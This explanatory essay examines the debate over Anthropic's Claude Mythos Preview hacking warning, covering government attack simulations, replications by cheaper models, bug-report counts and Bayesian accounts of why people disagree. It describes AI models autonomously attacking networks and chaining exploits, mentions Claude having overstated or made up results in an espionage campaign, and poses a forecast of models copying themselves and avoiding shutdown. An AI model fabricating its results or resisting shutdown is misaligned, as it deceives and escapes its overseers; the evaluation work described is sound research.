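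Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, with up to $100 million of free use. Rathod (2026), who writes a personal technical blog, noted that limiting access was a judgment call and that Anthropic's safety framework did not require it. Reports soon emerged that someone had gained unauthorised access through an outside supplier, and as of 29 April Anthropic had neither named the supplier nor explained how the breach happened, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), a summary by the accounting and advisory firm SingerLewak.

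### The British tests

UK AISI tested the model itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from a first look around to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In May it reported results for a newer version of the model and for a rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

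| Model | Full completions of The Last Ones | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |

No model had completed the simulation before. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

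The simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways. The attacker began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, some of the usual security tools were missing, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could break into well-defended ones. The test probably understated the model's ability in one respect, because its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. A patient attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often than three times in ten.

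The increase from three completions to six is limited evidence that the model had improved. If the two versions had been equally good, the newer one would still have come out at least that far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence. It represents an attack on industrial equipment. The April version never completed it because it got stuck in the part that involves ordinary computers, while the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

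The institute also measures how long a hacking task a model can complete reliably. Before April, it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, and the institute could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tests were nearly at the limit of what they could measure, since only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

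These results are the best independent support for Anthropic's warning, because a government body designed the tests and ran them on the restricted model. They also weaken the idea that no other model was comparable to Mythos Preview, since a competitor's model had matched its April score by May.

### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

Few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview, but anyone could test other models on its published discoveries. Stanislav Fort works at AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities and so gains if customers believe they don't need Anthropic's. Within two days of the announcement, his *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* described tests in which he showed small, cheap models, most of them free to download, only the flawed sections of FreeBSD and OpenBSD code.

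All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for AI use). The OpenBSD flaw was harder to identify. The program checked where a range of received data ended but not where it began. An attacker could therefore supply a starting number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed and the program treated the number as both too low and too high. Only one of the eight models reproduced this whole chain of reasoning, and another's answer described the code as robust.

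Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that the advantage lies in the software and expertise that direct a model's attention. Critics objected that he had directed the models' attention himself. One commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the models' task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding one in a haystack. Fort had in effect answered this objection in his post by arguing that a good system would narrow the search in the same way. Anthropic's set-up did narrow it, by giving each copy of the model one file. But a file can be much longer than the single function Fort supplied, and Mythos Preview ranked the files itself.

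A reader ran a more damaging test by giving one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on both versions. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18. The models were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw in the flawed code as in the repaired code, which is very little help to someone searching a large program. One model got every run right, so not every cheap model has this weakness. Fort argued that the surrounding system has to catch the false alarms.

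AISLE then tried the harder task of finding the FreeBSD flaw without hand-picked extracts. *System Over Model* reports that AISLE's scanning tool found it repeatedly, using very small models. For *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent researcher, clearbluejar, ran the same tool on about 50 FreeBSD files with two downloadable models. At first both seemed to have missed the flaw, though a second run complicated that result. AISLE has stronger evidence from flaws that nobody had pointed out to it. After Anthropic had finished scanning FreeBSD, AISLE looked at the same code and found three more flaws.

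These attempts make it doubtful that finding such flaws required Mythos Preview, but they have little bearing on the claim about exploits. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, and the flaw let an attacker deliver only about 304 at a time, so Mythos Preview split the attack over 15 network requests. When Fort gave the models he tested the same problem, none proposed this, although some suggested other approaches, which he didn't test. Fort wrote that his experiments do not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

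### One scan of curl

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. He was promised access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's programme but never received it, so someone who had access scanned curl for him and sent him the report. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), a page that collects several of his posts from May, the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. His security team reviewed them for a few hours and accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about documented behaviour, and the last was an ordinary bug.

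Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing". He acknowledged that curl is only one program and that the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. A model only somewhat better than those tools would therefore look unimpressive on curl, and a much better one might too, if there was little left to find. The scan also did not test the model's ability to build exploits.

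Later that month, Stenberg was worried about the number of security reports reaching curl. They were arriving at twice the rate of 2025, more than one a day, and were better than ever because researchers now use AI so well. With half the release cycle left, the team had already confirmed 12 vulnerabilities, a record, though none of the recent ones was severe. Stenberg was working such long hours that his wife had raised concerns. One of the best-informed critics of the Mythos announcement was therefore also reporting that AI in general had transformed the discovery of software flaws, which was a large part of Anthropic's warning.

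### Sceptics, defenders and governments

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, wrote the day after the announcement that "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played". His *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* relied on the Firefox test, what open models could do with simplified versions of the problem, and comparisons that showed only an incremental gain over recent models.

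Marcus's point about Firefox was correct. Carlini and colleagues had disclosed in a footnote that the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. But they also claimed that the model had written a different browser attack, which linked four flaws and escaped the sandbox. That attack was among the items they published only as hashes, so readers in April could not check the evidence that would have answered him.

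Marcus's May article, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, examined a different measurement, METR's time-horizon graph, which had alarmed many people online when METR added Mythos Preview with an estimate of at least 16 hours. That graph covers software tasks in general, so his criticism of it does not apply to the British network tests.

The writer Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, called the model's gain on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, "solid incremental progress more than a nightmarish leap". Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, so the share of failed tasks fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. The Firefox test shows a far bigger change. There was a similar dispute over general ability. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that the technologist Ramez Naam put the model on a scale that combines many benchmarks and found it well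 above Anthropic's trend but only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, questioned whether the calculation meant much.

Security specialists disagreed, largely depending on what they had been able to see. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, called it "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected mainly to the missing details and to Anthropic's attitude of "trust us". Organisations that had used the model were much more positive. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release while testing it, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, says in Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* that "defenders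 finally have a chance to win, decisively". The security company XBOW found the model a "significant step up over all existing models" on its own test of attacks on websites. Anthropic chose which of these comments to publish, but Mozilla changed its own product, which it had little reason to do unless the flaws were real.

Google and Microsoft, which both develop their own AI models, signed up as partners. This suggests they thought the model was worth trying, but they had reason to want free access to a competitor's best system even if they didn't believe the warning.

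Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the announcement appeared to make the Trump administration rethink its stance on AI regulation. Anthropic released the next version, Claude Mythos 5, and a related model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Three days later it suspended access to both to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog.

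### Counting the flaws and the repairs

The claim about thousands of serious vulnerabilities became easier to check as maintainers worked through the reports. Anthropic's first progress report, published on 22 May and also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave figures for more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had rated 6,202 of its findings in those projects as high or critical severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be high or critical.

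The model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity. Reviewers confirmed the high severity rating for only 69% of the reports that weren't false alarms, well below what the 89% agreement in April had led readers to expect. Based on these rates, Anthropic still projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software.

Maintainers were less impressed than the reviewers. Nearly five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers know how people use their software, though some may also be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical.

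By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Schneier thought there was "something fishy" in the low rate. Anthropic said the rate was low because barely half of the usual 90-day repair period had passed, some fixes go unannounced, and volunteers were so overwhelmed that some had asked it to slow down. Stenberg's account of his own workload makes that last reason easy to believe.

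The early date explains less of the low fix rate than Anthropic hoped. By the time of Garrity's analysis, the company had reported about 2,500 findings, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed, or 8%, up from 6% in May. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed, which would be about 17%, and Garrity could not reconcile the two totals. He also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 91% of the checked findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. That comparison is probably too harsh, because withdrawing a mistaken report takes less time than repairing a flaw, and nearly 2,100 reports were still waiting.

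About 90% of the 26,153 findings had not reached a maintainer. Outsiders can't check these. They also can't check most of the "more than ten thousand" serious flaws that Anthropic attributes to its partners' own searches, because those are mostly in private code. Delay also makes some of the evidence useless. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

### Wider access and faster rivals

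On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Its successors went to small groups of vetted organisations, according to the release log in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a three-level access scheme that lets qualifying security professionals apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions.

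In April Anthropic predicted that other developers would soon have similar models, and this is the part of the warning that events have most clearly confirmed. GPT-5.5 matched the April score on the British simulation within weeks, and in September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking. But because other developers caught up so quickly, the restriction can have achieved only a limited amount. Defenders got a head start of weeks or months, and maintainers had fixed only a small share of the reported flaws when the next strong models arrived.

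No one can know what attackers would have done if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The company argued in May that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. An absence of disasters since then could equally mean that the restriction worked or that the danger was never as great as Anthropic feared.

### Two earlier warnings

OpenAI faced the same difficulty in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs of English. The company published a research paper and a small version of the model, but held back the full one because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

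Outsiders could check the warning about GPT-2 far more thoroughly than the one about Mythos Preview. Two Brown University graduates built and released their own copy of the model in August 2019, using about $50,000 of computing, and anyone could examine the original from November. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, though the staged release had given researchers nine months to study the smaller versions before the full model came out.

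Anthropic's own report of November 2025 was much harder to check. It described a spying campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. It also disclosed that Claude had sometimes overstated its results or made them up.

Security researchers complained that the report lacked the usual technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses and file fingerprints. Without them, other companies could not search their own records for the same intruders, and outsiders could not test the estimate of how much the AI had done. Anthropic also did not name the victims, who might have confirmed parts of the story. With Mythos Preview, by contrast, each flaw that Anthropic reports goes to a maintainer who can run the code and reject the claim, as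 Stenberg's team did with four of the five flaws reported to it.

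## Why do people who see the same evidence reach different conclusions?

Unequal access to evidence explains part of the disagreement about Claude Mythos Preview, but people who had read the same public documents also disagreed. Probability theory shows that this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. It can also result from biased reading, which psychologists study.

### Updating with odds

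Bayes' rule is the standard method for changing a belief when new evidence arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds. A 30% chance that a model is dangerous means odds of 3 to 7. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it isn't. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

"Prior" means before the evidence and "posterior" means after it.

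In a hypothetical example, two readers both think there is a 30% chance that a developer's new model is dangerous. The developer then issues a warning. The trusting reader thinks developers usually warn the public when a model is dangerous. The suspicious reader thinks they warn mostly for publicity, and more often when there is no real danger.

| | Trusting reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
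| Belief that the model is dangerous, before | 30% | 30% |
| Probability of a warning if the danger is real | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a warning if it is not | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood ratio of a warning | 3 | 0.71 |
| Belief after a warning | 56% | 23% |
| Belief if the developer had stayed silent | 6% | 42% |

The trusting reader multiplies odds of 3 to 7 by 3 and gets 9 to 7, or about 56%. The suspicious reader multiplies the same odds by 5/7 and gets 15 to 49, or about 23%. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same warning. They move in opposite directions because they have different beliefs about when developers issue warnings, so opposite reactions to a system card don't show that anyone is irrational. However, at least one reader is wrong about how often developers warn about harmless models.

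The last row of the table shows how to catch bad reasoning. A warning makes the suspicious reader less worried, so silence must make them more worried. By their own figures, there is a 64% chance of a warning and a 36% chance of silence, and their average belief across the two outcomes is still 30%. A sceptic who dismisses a warning as marketing and also takes silence as a sign that there is nothing to report becomes less worried either way, which no set of probabilities can justify. A worried reader who treats a warning as a confession and silence as a cover-up makes the same mistake.

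People also hold different beliefs before they see the evidence. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend in Berkeley who reports seeing a coyote, which is believable, and then a polar bear, which is not. It is sensible to doubt her about the bear, even though this looks like confirmation bias, the habit of accepting whatever fits one's existing views. Someone who starts at 2% and trusts the developer as much as the trusting reader does would move only to about 6%. The gap between the two would grow from 28 percentage points to about 50, even though they read the warning in the same way.

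### Disagreeing about the source

If two readers agree on how probable a warning is when the model is dangerous and when it is not, the warning must shift their beliefs in the same direction. For their beliefs to shift in opposite directions, they must disagree about something besides whether the model is dangerous. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) work out when such a disagreement is enough, using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what depends on what. They distinguish networks in which two people with opposing views should both become more confident in their own views, both become less confident, or move so that one gains confidence while the other loses it.

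In the illustration, the extra disagreement could be only about whether the developer is candid. Suppose both readers agree that a candid developer warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.3 if not. They also agree that a publicity-seeking developer warns with probability 0.4 if the danger is real, because it fears regulators, and 0.8 if not. The trusting reader is sure that this developer is candid, and the suspicious reader thinks there is only a 20% chance of that. Averaging over the two kinds of developer, weighted by how likely each reader thinks each kind is, gives the figures in the table.

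The warning also lowers the suspicious reader's confidence that the developer is candid from 20% to 15%, because publicity-seeking developers issue more warnings than candid ones. The two readers therefore disagree more than before about both the company and the model.

Jern and colleagues use "belief polarisation" for cases in which people start on opposite sides and both become more confident. With the same numbers, this happens if the trusting reader starts at 60% and the suspicious reader at 40%. The warning moves the trusting reader up to 82% and the suspicious reader down to 32%.

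The proof shows only what people who follow Bayes' rule exactly could do. Earlier, *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2009) found in simulations that polarisation was relatively common among the models it considered, but the simulations did not measure how common it is among people. The 2014 paper by Jern and his co-authors comes closer to measuring that, with an experiment in which people tended to change their beliefs in the directions the theory predicted.

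### Would more evidence end the disagreement?

Older mathematical results support the common hope that enough shared evidence will eventually bring people to agree, but they assume that people know how likely each piece of evidence is under each possibility. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) drops that assumption. People in its model still follow Bayes' rule and see the same endless series of signals, but they are unsure how the signals relate to the truth.

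A simplified version shows how disagreement can last. Suppose the two readers want to know whether the most advanced models in general are dangerous, and they count how often developers issue warnings. If both knew that developers warn about 90% of models in a dangerous world and 30% in a safe one, a long enough count would settle the question. But suppose they don't know those rates, and the count settles at 60%. Both start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the models are dangerous. The trusting reader thinks a 60% warning rate is twice as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, so their odds double and their estimate rises to 46%. The suspicious reader thinks it is half as likely, so their odds halve and their estimate falls to 18%. Counting a thousand more announcements wouldn't bring them closer, because it would only confirm the 60% rate, which both already accept.

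Acemoglu and colleagues show that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about how to interpret evidence can leave people in substantial disagreement for ever. To identify when this happens, they add a technical assumption about how the uncertainty shrinks towards zero. The theorem does not predict that people will always go on disagreeing, but it does show that shared evidence cannot guarantee agreement. The political scientist John Bullock reaches a similar conclusion about voters, and argues that disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias.

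The deadlock in the illustration can end if outsiders later confirm that the danger behind a warning was real. When the danger is real, a candid developer warns with probability 0.9 and a publicity-seeker with probability 0.4, so one confirmed warning raises the suspicious reader's belief that the developer is candid from 20% to 36%, and a second raises it to 56%. Once that belief passes 40%, the reader starts to treat the developer's next warning as a reason for more worry instead of less. No number of unconfirmed warnings could have this effect. This is a reason to value software maintainers' slow work on Anthropic's reports, since each verdict helps both sceptics and believers judge how far to trust the rest. By the same reasoning, false alarms, such as the ones in curl, should somewhat reduce trust in Anthropic.

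People should also treat the disagreement of other informed people as evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with identical priors cannot disagree if their final opinions and rationality are common knowledge among them. But the paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. A developer's staff and its critics rarely start from the same beliefs.

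### When the reading is biased

One explanation from psychology is that people find evidence more convincing when it supports what they already believe. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed 48 undergraduates who either supported or opposed capital punishment two purported studies of whether the death penalty deters crime. One study seemed to support the student's view and the other seemed to contradict it. Students on both sides found the supportive study more convincing, in both its methods and its results. Lord and colleagues report that the students' beliefs shifted accordingly, leaving the two sides further apart.

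*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and then judged them weaker. Looking for flaws is a good habit, but someone who checks only one side's arguments will find flaws mostly on that side. Much of the debate about Mythos Preview looked like this. Critics found the footnote about the missing browser sandbox, and defenders found the weaknesses in the tests of small models. Both findings were correct, but a reader who followed only one side would have learned of only one of them.

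Later research found increased polarisation less often than biased reading of the evidence. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* distinguishes people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who had no firm view and develop a moderate one. It counts only the first change as genuine polarisation, which it finds is "a real but infrequent outcome" of seeing mixed evidence. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found substantial bias in how people assessed essays on two controversial subjects. They also found polarisation on capital punishment when people reported how their own attitudes had changed. Such reports are weaker evidence than comparing attitudes measured before and after, because people may misremember what they used to think.

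The polar bear example suggests a more charitable reading of the 1979 experiment. A student with good reasons to think that the death penalty deters crime could reasonably suspect an error in a study that found the opposite, so Jern and colleagues applied their analysis to several earlier studies of polarisation. But Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, points out a problem with such defences. Under the standard Bayesian assumptions, your belief today must equal your best estimate of what you will rationally believe tomorrow, as it did for the suspicious reader, whose average stayed at 30%. A person who can foresee that reading more will make them more sceptical violates this requirement, yet people can often predict how their opinions will drift. Dorst argues that such drift can still be rational if some of the standard assumptions are dropped for cases where the right response to the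 evidence isn't obvious.

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2019) explains polarisation by what people remember. A hypothetical reader of an ambiguous report first interprets it in light of their prior belief, then updates on that interpretation as if it were a clear fact. The reader therefore uses the prior belief twice, which is called "double updating".

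Another invented example shows how far apart people can move when they interpret uninformative evidence to fit what they already believe. One reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a model is dangerous and another thinks 40%. They see three reports, each of which is equally likely whether the model is dangerous or not, so neither reader should change their estimate. But the worried reader counts each report as a sign of danger, the doubtful reader counts each as a sign of safety, and both double the odds of their own view each time. After three reports, the worried reader puts the chance of danger at 92% and the doubtful reader puts it at 8%.

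METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol could have this effect, because they depended on how METR scored cheating. A reader might remember only the highest or lowest figure and forget that the result was ambiguous. Learning later that METR considered none of the figures robust would do little to change that reader's mind, because they no longer remember how METR arrived at the number. The suspicious reader in the first illustration is easier to correct, since they still remember the evidence and can reinterpret it.

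In a 2015 version of their paper, Fryer and colleagues concluded that this shortcut is the best available strategy for people who have limited memory and care mostly about the near future. In an even earlier version, they found that very patient people do better by interpreting ambiguous signals partly at random. The published paper also includes an online experiment in which people interpreted summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. The results were consistent with the model.

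Bias and honest differences in belief can look identical from outside, so observers can't tell which one explains a sceptic's reaction to a single warning. The sceptic's reactions to several pieces of evidence are more informative. Someone who says in advance what evidence would change their mind, and then changes it when that evidence appears, is probably not just interpreting everything to fit their existing view.

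### Eight weeks of argument about AI

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an experiment in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 22 participants to make predictions. Eleven were sceptical of the danger from AI. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were specialists. The other eleven were worried about AI, and most of them did research on it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended some of this second group.

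The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. They then spent eight weeks reading, arguing on a private forum, and holding video calls in which each person had to summarise the views of someone on the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

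The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the debate, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk, so the debate itself accounts for only part of the drop. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

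The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising ones, everyone estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the long-term risk if it happened. The table gives the median answers to the questions that mattered most to at least one side.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
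|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
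| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

The evaluators' finding was the best candidate for narrowing the gap. It would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 10. That is much stronger evidence than the warning in the first illustration was for the trusting reader, but it would still leave the sceptic at 1%. People whose initial estimates are far apart can still disagree widely after responding strongly to evidence.

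Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the expected effect of learning the answer for each pair of one sceptic and one worried participant. In the median pair, it would close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of nearly 23. Most of that comes from the possibility that evaluators find nothing, which would lower the worried participant's estimate from 22.9% to 19.4%. If evaluators did find the three abilities, that estimate would rise to 30.5% while the sceptic's stayed close to 0.2%, and the gap would grow to 30 points.

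Participants also disagreed about whether the finding should make them more or less worried. One worried participant would have become more alarmed, because it would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Another would have been slightly reassured, because it would show that evaluations were good enough to reveal such behaviour by 2030. A sceptic objected that the models might only barely have the abilities, and that the discovery would make people improve their safeguards. This is a real example of the disagreement between the trusting and suspicious readers, in which everyone accepts the finding but disagrees about what sort of world would produce it.

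The question that ranked highest for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate would drop to 6% if the safety researchers became more optimistic, and the sceptics' would not change. Following colleagues may be sensible, because a respected colleague who changes their mind is probably responding to important news. But if everyone waits for their own colleagues to change their minds first, both sides could keep their current views for a long time.

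Some disagreements were smaller than they appeared. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median probability was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The groups disagreed most about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

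Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* attributes much of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants thought about the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. One commenter suggested that worried people need long arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, so the burden of proof falls on them. Another agreed but didn't think this excused the long arguments, because in their view long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong.

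The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how often discussion changes minds in general. Participants were also predicting how they would react to events, and their actual reactions may differ. Still, the result fits experience in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked on a joint study with an intellectual opponent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

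### Have experts changed their forecasts since?

The institute now runs a larger panel of AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In mid-2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that goes up to 10. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

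| Average forecast for 2040 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Most people changed their forecasts little over nine months of rapid progress, although the averages rose. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew slightly.

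The narrowing suggests that steady, measurable progress may bring forecasters closer to agreement than eight weeks of debate did. But the scale measures how important AI will be, not how dangerous, so a person could rate AI at level 9 and expect mainly benefits. The survey also closed before the attack on Hugging Face in July, so it cannot show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

Forecasters who agree with one another can still be inaccurate. All three groups gave median forecasts of between 3 and 4 hours for the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Mythos Preview to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so a model had nearly reached the year-end forecasts with more than seven months to go.

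Much of the spread in such forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the two contributed about equally to the total variation. An expert who gives a wide range of possible outcomes may still consider a colleague's different best guess quite likely. Press reports that quote one number from each of them make the two sound more opposed than they are.

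### Agreeing on the facts and still disagreeing

People can also share the same probabilities and still argue, because they are answering different questions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die. You know that one face has a star and two do not, and you can't see the other three. You could reasonably answer 1 in 6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4 in 6 if asked whether one could. CSET calls the lower figure belief and the higher one plausibility, and argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk. Someone who says "We cannot rule out Critical" is talking about plausibility, while a critic who replies that nobody has shown the model to be Critical is talking about belief, so both can be correct.

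People also disagree about how much proof to demand before making a claim. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the novices with AI did better at growing cells, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. A scientist who follows that standard will report that the trial did not demonstrate an effect, while a security official may report that AI probably helped. Both could assign the same probability to a real effect, because the standard is meant for limiting how often scientists publish false claims, not for deciding when a security risk warrants concern.

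The choice of standard depends partly on which error is worse. Suppose that acting on a false alarm does harm F and ignoring a real danger does harm M. If those are the only two possible errors and the only options are to act or wait, acting is better on average when the probability of danger is greater than F / (F + M). This threshold is 10% for someone who thinks a missed danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% for someone who thinks the two are equally bad. If both put the probability at 30%, the first should act and the second should wait, even though they agree about the facts. The trusting and suspicious readers, at 56% and 23%, disagree much more about the facts, but both would act if they shared the 10% threshold. In practice, governments seldom have only two options or know how large either harm would be.

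Participants in the 2023 experiment spent eight weeks arguing over the exact size of the risk, but for some of the sceptics the number had little bearing on what anyone should do about it. One considered a 1% risk high. Another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

*Big bang, low bar* argues that when the possible harm is extreme, people should need very little evidence to take a warning seriously. It criticises a *Nature* editorial for dismissing the concerns of leading AI scientists such as Stuart Russell as fearmongering, but does not take a side on whether they are right. The obvious objection is that people can imagine almost anything causing an extreme disaster, so a low bar would let in too many warnings. The strength of this objection depends on what taking a warning seriously involves. Investigating a warning costs much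 less than stopping a company's work, so it takes less evidence to justify. Someone could consistently think that a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies paying for independent tests but not halting the training of a model.

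## Should a developer's warning about its own product be believed?

A warning should persuade readers only as far as they trust the reasons for giving it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the public and the United Nations that their companies' most advanced models were dangerous. Investors at the time expected both companies to sell shares on the stock market, and critics thought this was much of the reason for the warnings.

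### What the companies stand to gain

The simplest objection to a developer's warning is that it is an advertisement, because a model that sounds powerful enough to threaten humanity also sounds powerful enough to do any office job. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, dismissed Claude Mythos Preview in April as nonsense and self-delusion. He saw the claims about it as a marketing stunt, according to Public Policy's *I dubbi del settore sulle reali capacità del nuovo modello di Anthropic*.

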